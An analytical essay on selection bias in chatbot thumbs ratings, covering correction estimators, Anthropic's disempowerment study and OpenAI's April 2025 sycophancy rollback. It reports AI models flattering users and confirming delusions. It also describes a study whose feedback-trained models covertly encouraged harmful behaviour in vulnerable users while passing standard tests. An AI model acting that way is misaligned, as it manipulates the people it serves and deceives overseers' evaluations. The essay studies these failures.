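Each topic again has three unknowns (q, r₁ and r₀) but only two equations, one for the thumbs-up rate, q × r₁, and one for the thumbs-down rate, (1 − q) × r₀. The 18 topics therefore supply 36 counts for 54 unknowns. Any estimator needs information from outside these counts to produce an answer, and the estimates in the simulation differ mainly because the estimators use different information.

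Five of the seven are Bayesian models. Each combines the counts with a prior, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The resulting 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the priors and the rest of the model are right.

| Estimator | What it assumes about rating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | Everyone is equally likely to rate | 26.2% | |
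| Inverse propensity weighting | Within a topic, everyone is equally likely to rate | 37.9% | |
| Basic | The same, with small topics pulled toward the average | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Corrected-Global | r₁, r₀ and q are the same in all topics | 37% | 19% to 59% |
| Enhanced | r₁ and r₀ are the same in all topics, but q varies | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | r₁ and r₀ vary by topic, with vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
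| Hierarchical-Informed | r₁ and r₀ vary by topic, with informative priors on r₁ and κ | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

The true share is 62.5%, and only the last interval contains it.

The Basic model closely resembles multilevel regression with post-stratification, a polling method for estimating opinion in small groups. It stabilizes estimates for topics with few ratings, but it assumes r₁ equals r₀ within each topic, so it keeps the error of post-stratification. Its narrow interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

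The Enhanced model assumes that the same two rating rates apply to every topic, which reduces the unknowns to 20, fewer than the 36 counts. Under this assumption, a topic with more ratings per conversation must have more dissatisfied users. But the simulator gave each topic its own rating habits, and those differences appeared in the model's estimates as differences in quality. The final estimate was 22 points too high, with an interval less than three points wide.

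The Hierarchical-Sentiment model makes no such simplification, and Morandi and Viswanathan describe its wide interval as an honest reflection of what the data cannot determine. Yet the interval ends ten points short of the true value. The model's vague priors are the same for r₁ and r₀, so a κ below 1 is as plausible in advance as a κ above 1. When the data cannot determine a quantity, such a prior still pulls the estimate toward its centre, which here meant little or no correction.

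A developer cannot tell whether the informed model or the Basic model is right by checking which fits the ratings better. Leave-one-out cross-validation scores how well a model predicts each topic's counts after fitting the others, with higher scores being better. The informed model scored −133.6 and the Basic model −134.7, a difference smaller than its standard error, although their estimates of satisfaction are 18 points apart. The Enhanced model scored −220.9, so a developer can at least use the ratings to rule out some wrong assumptions. The ratings cannot distinguish between two models that predict the same counts for different reasons, as Molenberghs and colleagues proved in general. For this reason, Morandi and Viswanathan advise testing correction methods on simulated data where the truth is known.

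### What the priors contribute

The informed model's two priors concern only rating behaviour. The first puts the rating rate of satisfied users at around 7%, with roughly two-thirds of the probability between 4% and 11%. The second puts κ at around 2.5, with a similar share between 1.4 and 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan stress that the model has no informative prior on quality, and conclude that generic knowledge of the feedback channel is enough to recover quality.

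A prior on behaviour still has consequences for quality, though, because the two equations link them. In this stream, the overall estimate depends heavily on the assumed κ:

| Assumed κ | Satisfaction implied by 26.2% positive ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 2.5 | 47% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 64% |

Someone who knew only that κ was somewhere between 2 and 5 would have a range of 22 points.

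The prior on r₁ affects the estimate even more directly. Thumbs-up appear on 4.4% of the simulated conversations. If satisfied users click 7% of the time, then 4.4% divided by 7%, or about 62%, of conversations must have been satisfactory. This is almost exactly the true share because the simulator drew r₁ evenly between 2% and 12%, which averages 7%. A prior centred on 5% would have given 87%, and one centred on 10% would have given 44%. The full model estimated 54.8%, between the 62% implied by the prior on r₁ and the 47% implied by the other prior.

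Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they calibrated the 7% on "a representative historical window for the UltraFeedback simulator". That is a legitimate way to test whether the model works when its priors are about right, but it is weak evidence that a developer's rough guess would work as well.

The same limitation affects Morandi and Viswanathan's most impressive result. When they redrew the rating habits and the ratings 50 times, the informed model's interval contained the truth every time and the Basic model's never did. But all 50 sets of habits came from the distribution that the 7% already matched. The intervals were also wide, with a median width of about 40 points. At the main setting, the interval runs from 37.6% to 72.0%. Judging about 30 randomly chosen conversations would give an equally narrow interval with no assumption about κ. More thumbs ratings would not reveal κ,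 although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a tighter estimate needs more data.

The strength of selection also varied across runs. The informed model's errors were 12.5, 4.4, 7.7 and 12.9 points as the highest κ rose from 1 to 30. At the two strongest settings, it was far more accurate than post-stratification. When κ was 1 throughout, it was the least accurate of the seven methods, because its priors assume a difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users that did not exist. The true share of good answers was 62.5% in every run, so an analyst who ignored the ratings and always answered 50% would have been off by 12.5 points each time, about as much as the informed model at its worst. To show that the model's estimates change with answer quality, the simulation would have to include streams where 30% or 90% of the answers were good.

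### Setting the priors from a dashboard

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan propose calculating the priors' centres from the feedback dashboard. The developer doubles the thumbs-up rate to get r₁ and divides the thumbs-down rate by the thumbs-up rate to get κ. In their example, 5% of interactions have a thumbs-up and 10% have a thumbs-down, so r₁ is 10% and κ is 2. They write that this method requires no labels and no estimate of average quality.

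However, the shortcut implies an estimate of average quality that is always 50%. In the example, 5% divided by 10% is one half, and odds of 1 to 2 multiplied by a κ of 2 are even. The same cancellation occurs for any pair of numbers on the dashboard. In *Who's in Charge?*, 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude had a thumbs-up. The shortcut would set κ at 0.25 and put satisfaction at 50%, while the paper's default κ of 2.5 would put it at 91%.

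Morandi and Viswanathan anticipate the charge of circularity. They reply that the priors are wide enough to absorb a wrong guess about quality if the true share is between 30% and 70%, which they consider a generous range for any commercial product. For their example dashboard, that range implies an r₁ between 7% and 17% and a κ between 0.9 and 4.7. Both extend beyond the bands that are supposed to contain them, which are 4% to 11% for r₁ and 1.4 to 4.6 for κ. The 30% to 70% range also excludes the one production system they cite, whose satisfaction rate they give as 83%.

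Their other support is a set of unnamed industry surveys that find between 1.5 and 6 negative responses for every positive one. This is a ratio of counts, whereas κ is a ratio of rates. The two are equal only if half of all users are satisfied. If 80% are satisfied, count ratios of 1.5 to 6 correspond to a κ between 6 and 24.

A measured κ would be far more useful than a guessed one. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small "anchor set" of conversations with human judgements. If those conversations are a random sample, the developer can use them as an audit sample and calculate κ from them. Morandi and Viswanathan expect such knowledge to carry over to later models as long as the buttons stay the same, but users' habits would have to stay the same too.

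### How often users rate in practice

Morandi and Viswanathan put rating rates in production at 0.5% to 5%, but their simulated users had a rate of 16.7%, more than three times the top of that range. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant at Google, 372 developers held about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks in 2025 and left thumbs ratings in about 120 of them, or 2%. The rate per turn was lower, at 0.6%, because a conversation averaged nearly six turns.

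A lower rating rate does not change the bias if satisfied and dissatisfied users both rate less often by the same factor, but it leaves fewer ratings per topic. At 2%, the 10,232 simulated conversations would have yielded about 205 ratings, or 11 per topic instead of roughly 95. A busy service can compensate by collecting more conversations. The default prior is harder to fix. If only 2% of conversations have any rating, at most 2% can have a thumbs-up, and a 7% rating rate among satisfied users would then mean that fewer than 30% of users were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan tell developers to recalibrate, but their dashboard shortcut for doing so leads back to 50%.

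Users' messages contain more feedback than their thumbs ratings do, and a larger share of it is negative. In the Google study, a language model classified about 7% of developers' messages as negative and 1% as positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447, so about one conversation in eight contained some signal. Negative signals therefore outnumber positive ones by about 7 to 1 in the Google study and 2.5 to 1 in WildChat, whereas positive ratings outnumber negative ones by nearly 4 to 1 in the Claude thumbs.

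These ratios partly reflect what counts as feedback. *WildFeedback* counts "revise it" as a sign of dissatisfaction, and users who want changes have a practical reason to write again, while satisfied users can leave. A developer who based a prior for thumbs ratings on written replies, or on another company's thumbs ratings, could get even the direction of the correction wrong.

Real feedback also violates the simulator's assumption that a positive response always means a good answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In one of its examples, a user responds positively after getting the chatbot to bypass its safety rules. A correction for selection would treat that response as evidence of a good conversation and might give it extra weight.

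Morandi and Viswanathan dropped the other half of the UltraFeedback conversations, which belonged to no topic, because sparse regions of the data cannot support an estimate for each topic. The omission seems harmless in this dataset, since the topic-weighted estimate came so close to 62.5% when κ was 1. In a live product, though, unusual requests may well be the ones a chatbot handles badly, and leaving them out changes the population that the estimate describes. Pooling them into one "other" group would at least keep them in the average, but the result would still depend on ignorable selection within a very mixed group.

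### The claimed production gap

To show that selection bias matters in practice, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with 34% positive ratings and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. This 49-point gap would be larger than any in their simulation. Their source is *Bias-corrected multi-agent user feedback analysis system for LLM performance optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which is a public description of an invention meant to stop others from patenting it. Its abstract describes a system that corrects ratings automatically and contains no data. Morandi is an author of both works. The 0.5% to 5% range for rating rates comes from the same source.

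The two numbers are at least arithmetically possible. Morandi and Viswanathan report that rating rates in the deployment differed by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction. Suppose 17% of conversations are of a type that satisfies only 24% of users, the rest satisfy 95%, and users rate the first type 28 times as often. The raw ratings would then be 35% positive, and post-stratification would correctly return 83%.

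But the "recovered" 83% is a corrected estimate. According to Morandi and Viswanathan, the core method in the defensive publication is the one they call Basic. In their simulation, Basic missed the true value by 26 points, and its interval contained that value in none of the 50 repetitions. The true figure for the deployment would be above 83% if dissatisfied users also rated more often within each type of interaction, and lower if satisfied users did. Morandi and Viswanathan leave confirmation on a production system with labelled conversations to future work, so the 49 points measure how far the method moved the estimate, and nobody has yet shown that the corrected estimate is accurate.

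## Claude conversations: the rated sample and the random sample

To measure selection in a live product, a developer needs a random sample of conversations and a sample of rated ones, both judged in the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came close to this for Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They ran similar classifiers on 1,499,397 random consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, and on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They were studying harm to users, and they needed the rated conversations to see how it had changed over a year because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations sooner.

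### What the classifiers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call this harm disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does afterwards, so they measured "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects.

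Disempowerment potential comes in three forms. Claude might agree that a neighbour is spying on the user through a smart TV (reality distortion potential). A user might keep asking Claude whether they are a good person and accept its answer (value judgment distortion potential). Or Claude might write every message to a romantic partner for a user who sends them unchanged (action distortion potential). Each form has four levels, from none to severe. For reality distortion, failing to challenge a minor factual error is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. The study also graded four "amplifying factors", such as the user being in a vulnerable state, which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely.

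Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Only 7.35% of the random sample reached Opus.

To check the grading, one person graded 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. To check the screening, Sharma and colleagues ran the full classifiers on 5,000 conversations without discarding any. The screener would have discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

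Both checks used rated conversations, and nobody read the transcripts in the random sample, so the classifiers' accuracy there is extrapolated. The 50 conversations were also chosen to overrepresent severe cases, so they are a poor guide to how often the classifiers mistakenly flag an ordinary conversation.

### How over-represented the flagged conversations are

The paper gives approximate rates for the latest months of rated data, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives most of the matching rates for the random sample.

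| Classification | Random sample, December 2025 | Rated sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reality distortion potential | 1.7% | About 5%, November 2025 | 3.0 |
| Moderate user vulnerability | 1.8% | About 4%, November 2025 | 2.2 |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | About 1%, August 2025 | 21 |
| Passed the screener | 7.35% | 21.6% of the 5,000 test conversations | 2.9 |

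An analyst with only the rated sample would have overestimated how common mild reality distortion potential is by a factor of about three. We can apply the odds identity to flagged and unflagged conversations, instead of dissatisfied and satisfied users, to compare how often users rated each kind. The odds of mild reality distortion potential are about 1 to 19 among rated conversations and 1 to 59 in the random sample, so users were about 3.1 times as likely to rate a conversation with it as one without it. This calculation does not require knowing how often people rate Claude overall.

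Sharma and colleagues warn against directly comparing absolute rates in the two samples, because the people who rate are self-selected. Here the ratios are meant to measure that self-selection, but other differences between the samples also affect them.

The rated data end in November, with only 6,475 conversations from that month, while the random sample comes from December. Since the rates had been rising, rated conversations from December might have shown a larger gap. The third row probably overstates the gap, because it compares an August peak in the rated data with a December figure, and the rated rate had partly fallen since August. Even if the rated rate had halved, the ratio would still be about 10. However, the classifier behind that row had been checked on only a handful of positive examples.

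The mix of models also differed. In December, 62% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% used Haiku 4.5 and 13% used Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out in late November, so few if any rated conversations could have used it.

Classification can also distort the comparison. The rated conversations had their images removed and included only the turns before the rated message, so anything alarming that happened later wasn't counted. The screener misses more mild cases than severe ones, and nobody measured how many it missed in the random sample. False alarms also pull the ratio toward 1. If the true rates were 1% and 4% and the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.5% of all other conversations in both samples, the measured rates would be about 1.5% and 4.5%, a ratio of 3 instead of 4.

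The two samples may also differ in account type. The random sample contains only consumer conversations, but members of workplace accounts can also rate chats if the account's owner allows it, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. If the rated sample includes workplace accounts, they probably add routine work and make the gap look smaller.

The estimate of two to three times over-representation is therefore rough, but the screener row supports it. That row depends only on the first and simplest classification, and its ratio is also close to 3.

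### Topic and length as possible causes

Some of this selection may be ignorable once the right characteristics, such as topic, are recorded. In the random sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% in software development. If people rate personal conversations more often than coding sessions, flagged conversations will be over-represented in the rated sample even if users within each topic rate at random. Post-stratification by topic would test whether this explains the over-representation, but Sharma and colleagues sorted the rated sample into finer topics than the random one, so the published categories do not match.

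Conversation length may matter just as much. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), every response on Claude.ai has its own thumbs buttons, so a long conversation offers more chances to click. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being rated, a conversation with five responses has a 0.5% chance of entering the rated sample, and one with fifty has a 4.9% chance. Severe cases were often long. In one cluster, where Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, conversations typically ran 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Length could produce a threefold gap even if satisfaction had no effect on whether users rate. A developer records the length of every conversation and could weight by it.

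### A rise over time

In the rated sample, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took several months, and Sharma and colleagues would have expected a sudden step if the new models were the only cause.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the increase. The six riskiest topics made up a growing share of the rated conversations, which would by itself raise the overall rate. But the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot be the only cause. Signs of user vulnerability increased most among the amplifying factors. The researchers thought it unlikely that users' lives had become so much harder in a year. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their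 troubles, or vulnerable people may have become a larger share of the users who give ratings.

The remaining explanation is that Claude got better at ordinary tasks. If fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. In an invented example, users rate flagged conversations and capability failures 5% of the time, and everything else 0.5% of the time. Flagged conversations stay at 1% of traffic while failures drop from 10% to 2%.

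| Per 100,000 conversations | Conversations before | Ratings before | Conversations after | Ratings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Capability failures | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Everything else | 89,000 | 445 | 97,000 | 485 |
| All | 100,000 | 995 | 100,000 | 635 |
| Flagged share of ratings | | 5.0% | | 7.9% |

The share of rated conversations that are flagged rises by more than half, even though flagged conversations are exactly as common overall as before and each type of user rates just as often. Anyone who treated the rated sample as representative of all traffic would conclude that an improved model had become more harmful.

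The study's monthly approval figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the real increase could come from a drop in thumbs-down ratings. If thumbs-down ratings fall while the numbers of thumbs-up and flagged ratings stay the same, the flagged share grows by the same factor as the positive share. In the example, if users give failures a thumbs-down and everything else a thumbs-up, the positive share rises from 50% to 84%. Claude's rose much less, from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, a factor of at most 1.15. Between May and October 2025, which includes the sharp increase, the positive share rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, which would have raised a flagged share of 5.0% to 5.1%.

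So the disappearance of complaints explains little of the summer's increase, unless users also changed how often they rate conversations that went well. They may have, because people stop remarking on things they have come to expect, such as working code. If users in the example began rating unflagged conversations half as often, and flagged ones as often as before, the flagged share would climb from 7.9% to 14.6%. The positive share would only move from 84% to 85%, which is too little to reveal the change.

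### False swings in election polls

Pollsters have met the same problem. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, support for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney seemed to swing widely, especially around the first debate. *Don’t believe the bounce* (2016) reports that fewer than 2% of respondents to a survey on Microsoft's Xbox changed their preference in the final month. Two-thirds of the apparent swings came from changes in how willing each party's supporters were to respond. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, likewise found that campaign events changed who answered each day more than they changed how people intended to vote.

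Gelman and colleagues could tell these apart because some of their data came from panels, which question the same people repeatedly. They could also correct for the changing sample with multilevel regression and post-stratification. A chatbot developer could build a similar panel from accounts that gave ratings both before and after the increase. A rise within those accounts could not be due to new raters, but it could still be due to a change in what the existing raters chose to rate.

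A simpler solution is to classify a small random sample every month before deleting it, and keep only the counts. Anthropic's study of personal guidance came closer to this by taking its rates from a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. It used rated conversations to check some of its automatic grades by hand and to run stress tests, in which new models continued conversations where earlier models had flattered the user. But it measured sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), so its rates cannot extend the series on disempowerment potential.

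### What the extra approval can show

Approval was above the 79.8% baseline for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three forms, and Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across topics. Approval fell well below the baseline when users showed signs of regret after they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment. It stayed above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

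If the moderate and severe cases are over-represented in the rated sample, as the mild ones are, most of their extra ratings are thumbs-up from satisfied users, in conversations that may be bad for them. This differs from the earlier examples, where angry users' complaints made a model look worse than it was.

Whether users in general prefer flagged conversations depends on the users who left no rating. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with flagged and unflagged conversations alike. Among unflagged ones κ is 1, so 80% of ratings are positive. Among flagged ones, dissatisfied users rate half as often as satisfied users, so κ is 0.5 and 89% of ratings are positive. The nine-point advantage then comes entirely from differences in who rates. Dissatisfied users might plausibly rate flagged conversations less often because a rating sends the conversation to Anthropic, and someone embarrassed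 by what they confided may prefer to leave without rating. But dissatisfied users may instead be especially eager to rate flagged conversations, in which case the true preference for these conversations is stronger than it appears in the ratings.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer to the same message. Rating every conversation would not provide this information. An unflagged conversation may have a lower rating because the code did not run, which has nothing to do with how much the user deferred to Claude.

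The study also compared each topic's monthly popularity, measured as its share of the rated conversations, with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential, on the theory that users would return to topics where they liked the effect. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But the rates were generally rising over the 14 months, so a topic gaining share would tend to show a positive correlation and a topic losing share a negative one. The correlations may therefore reflect little more than changes in the mix of topics among rated conversations.

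The approval figures do support the narrower conclusion that a reward model trained on these thumbs ratings could learn to favour disempowering answers, whatever the users who left no rating thought, because it learns only from the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this had happened in one of Anthropic's existing preference models, which are reward models trained to predict which answers people prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and repeatedly picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and its preference for disempowering answers was weaker than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest.

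## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: selected ratings as a training reward

A reward model trained on thumbs ratings can favour answers that please users without helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained with such a reward and began withdrawing it four days later because the chatbot had become too agreeable.

### What OpenAI reported

The update changed GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company trains such updates, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

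The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Such A/B tests track thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

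OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish how many users rated responses, who they were, or how much weight the thumbs reward had. It also did not discuss selective rating in its account, so whether this contributed is an open question.

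### When selection changes the ranking of answers

In log-odds, the identity for the share of positive ratings becomes a subtraction:

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) − log κ

Subtracting log κ from every score preserves the order of the answers if κ is the same for all of them, but can reverse it if κ varies between answers, as in the earlier example of short and long answers.

For training, κ only has to be the same for all answers to a given prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of reward training:

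new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. Lowering all their rewards by log κ shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the trained model is the same. It is also the same if κ is 6 for debugging and 2 for recipes, as long as the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

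The harm arises when κ differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose users ask for opinions on their business plans. An honest answer satisfies 80% of them, but the other 20% are annoyed and four times as likely to rate it as the satisfied users. A flattering answer satisfies only 70%, and the disappointed users are just as likely to rate it as the satisfied ones, so κ is 1. The honest answer then gets 50% positive ratings and the flattering one gets 70%.

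If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, the reward is the log-odds, and β is 1, then under the formula, training on every user's satisfaction would make the model give the honest answer 63% of the time. Training on the ratings would make it do so only 30% of the time.

Selection reverses the order of two answers when the ratio of their κs exceeds the ratio of their true odds of satisfying a user. The true odds here are 4 for the honest answer and 2.33 for the flattering one, so the honest answer's κ has to be more than 1.7 times the flattering answer's. If the flattering answer satisfied 78% of users, the honest answer's κ would only have to be 13% larger.

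Even a constant κ can change which answer scores higher when a developer adds the share of positive ratings to other rewards. Suppose answer A satisfies 90% of users and answer B 80%, but B scores 0.15 higher for accuracy. Adding true satisfaction to accuracy puts B ahead, 0.95 to 0.90. With κ at 4 for both, the positive shares are 69% and 50%, so A leads, 0.69 to 0.65, because selection has widened the gap in satisfaction from 10 points to 19. A thumbs reward could weaken another signal in this way, although adding any new signal dilutes the rest.

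### Whether users simply like agreement

A simpler explanation for the April update is that typical users like agreement in the moment, whether or not they rate. Both explanations can produce exactly the same ratings, as in this example with 10,000 conversations for each answer:

| Explanation | Answer | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
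|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective rating | Honest | 80% | 1% | 4% | 80 | 80 |
| Selective rating | Flattering | 70% | 1% | 1% | 70 | 30 |
| Users like agreement | Honest | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 80 | 80 |
| Users like agreement | Flattering | 70% | 1% | 1% | 70 | 30 |

Experiments that ask every participant for a judgement largely remove selective rating, and their results support the simpler explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. People who picked it were especially likely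 to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. On average, people rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5 with the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 4.41 with the version given no special instructions. But the latter was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and the two versions instructed to be more sycophantic did not get significantly higher ratings.

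Participants therefore penalised the more independent model but did not reward extra flattery, which is what the April update added. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small preference for flattery. The instructions also changed the model's warmth and tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Sycophancy can also arise before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Earlier training may therefore explain why an ordinary chatbot is agreeable, but the April incident was a noticeable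 jump between two versions of a chatbot already in use. A new reward could have caused that jump even if most of the sycophancy came from earlier training.

A developer could tell the two explanations apart by showing randomly chosen users one of the two answers and asking each user for a rating. If nearly everyone responded, the honest answer would score 80% if selective rating is the explanation and 50% if users like agreement. The flattering answer would score 70% in either case.

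An ordinary A/B test cannot do this with voluntary thumbs ratings, because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the users who choose to rate can still differ. In the selective-rating case, the flattering model would score 20 points higher in the test while satisfying fewer people. Usage does not depend on who clicks a thumb, so higher usage would be some evidence that people liked the new model. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each measure.

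Weighting helps only if selection is the problem. If it is, weighting by the true rating rates would restore the 80% and 70%, but post-stratifying by topic would not. The developer would need an audit sample large enough to estimate κ separately for honest and flattering answers.

If users simply like agreement, the ratings in the table already represent all users, and weighting them still leaves the flattering answer ahead. The problem is then measurement error, because satisfaction in the moment is a poor measure of whether an answer helped. OpenAI leaned toward this explanation in its first statement, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

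The two effects can also combine. The log-odds gap between the flattering and honest scores is the gap in true satisfaction plus the gap due to κ, and a reward model learns only the total. Shapira and colleagues proved that light training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than correcting ones, regardless of why the rewards are higher.

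### How training changes later ratings

Once a developer trains on ratings, the new model gives different answers, and users' next ratings are of those answers. Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the first step of this feedback loop. Its reward model learned only to predict hearts, so dissatisfied users' rating habits had no effect on the scores. Han and colleagues report that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often left one when ending a chat.

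Training on hearts then raised the share of replies containing goodbyes from 0.72% in the original model to 2.0% after moderate training and 2.8% after aggressive training. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Aggressive training raised the rate of hearts by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. A second round of training on the aggressive version's replies would start with nearly four times as many goodbyes as the first. Rewards learned from other optional actions, such as copying text, could create similar feedback loops.

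Users can also change how they use a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some who noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. They no longer rate the kind of conversation that put them off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop, in which a model's effects make some groups shrink or disappear in later training data.

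Suppose that flattery satisfies 90% of one group of 50,000 users and 50% of another group of the same size, or 70% overall. If 20,000 people in the second group leave, satisfaction among the remaining users is 75%. The model appears to have improved by five points, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. An audit sample of current conversations would show the same false improvement because it would exclude the people who left. The developer would have to follow a fixed set of accounts, and survey even those who stopped using the chatbot, to detect the error.

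A small group can also influence training without shifting the average much. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

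The simulation shows what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. Selective rating could make the problem worse. If that 2% rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 17% of the ratings.

### OpenAI's remedies

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These changes help under either explanation, because the tests do not depend on which users rate or what they enjoy, but someone has to think of the right test. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests than before training, and sometimes better.

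OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help detect answers that please people at first but disappoint them later, but long-term measures also have a selection problem if they cover only the users who stay. They may also be correlated with short-term measures. At Meta, new users who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, so tracking retention alone might not have revealed problems with a model trained to earn hearts.

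Another proposal was an optional "alpha" phase for users interested in giving feedback before a launch. Volunteers can find problems that staff miss, and a single clear report of a harmful conversation is useful whoever sends it. But their feedback is a poor basis for predicting how many users will like an update, because they select themselves twice, by joining and by choosing what to report. They might judge the update more leniently or more harshly than most users would.

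OpenAI could improve the phase by inviting accounts at random, randomly assigning those who accept to the old or new model, and asking all of them for ratings immediately and again some weeks later. If nearly all of them answered, the ratings would give a fair comparison of the two models among volunteers. The result would apply to other users only if people who declined would have compared the models in the same way as volunteers with the same recorded characteristics.

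## Copies, clicks and replies: estimating who would have responded

Developers can also learn from what users do for their own purposes, such as copying or sharing an answer. These actions are selective too, because someone who copies a recipe probably liked it, but someone who read it and started cooking may have liked it just as much. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model on copies along with a response propensity model that estimates how likely a satisfied user was to copy each answer. ImplicitRM calculates a propensity from the text of each prompt and answer, whereas weighting by topic gives all conversations on a topic the same propensity.

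### Four groups of answers

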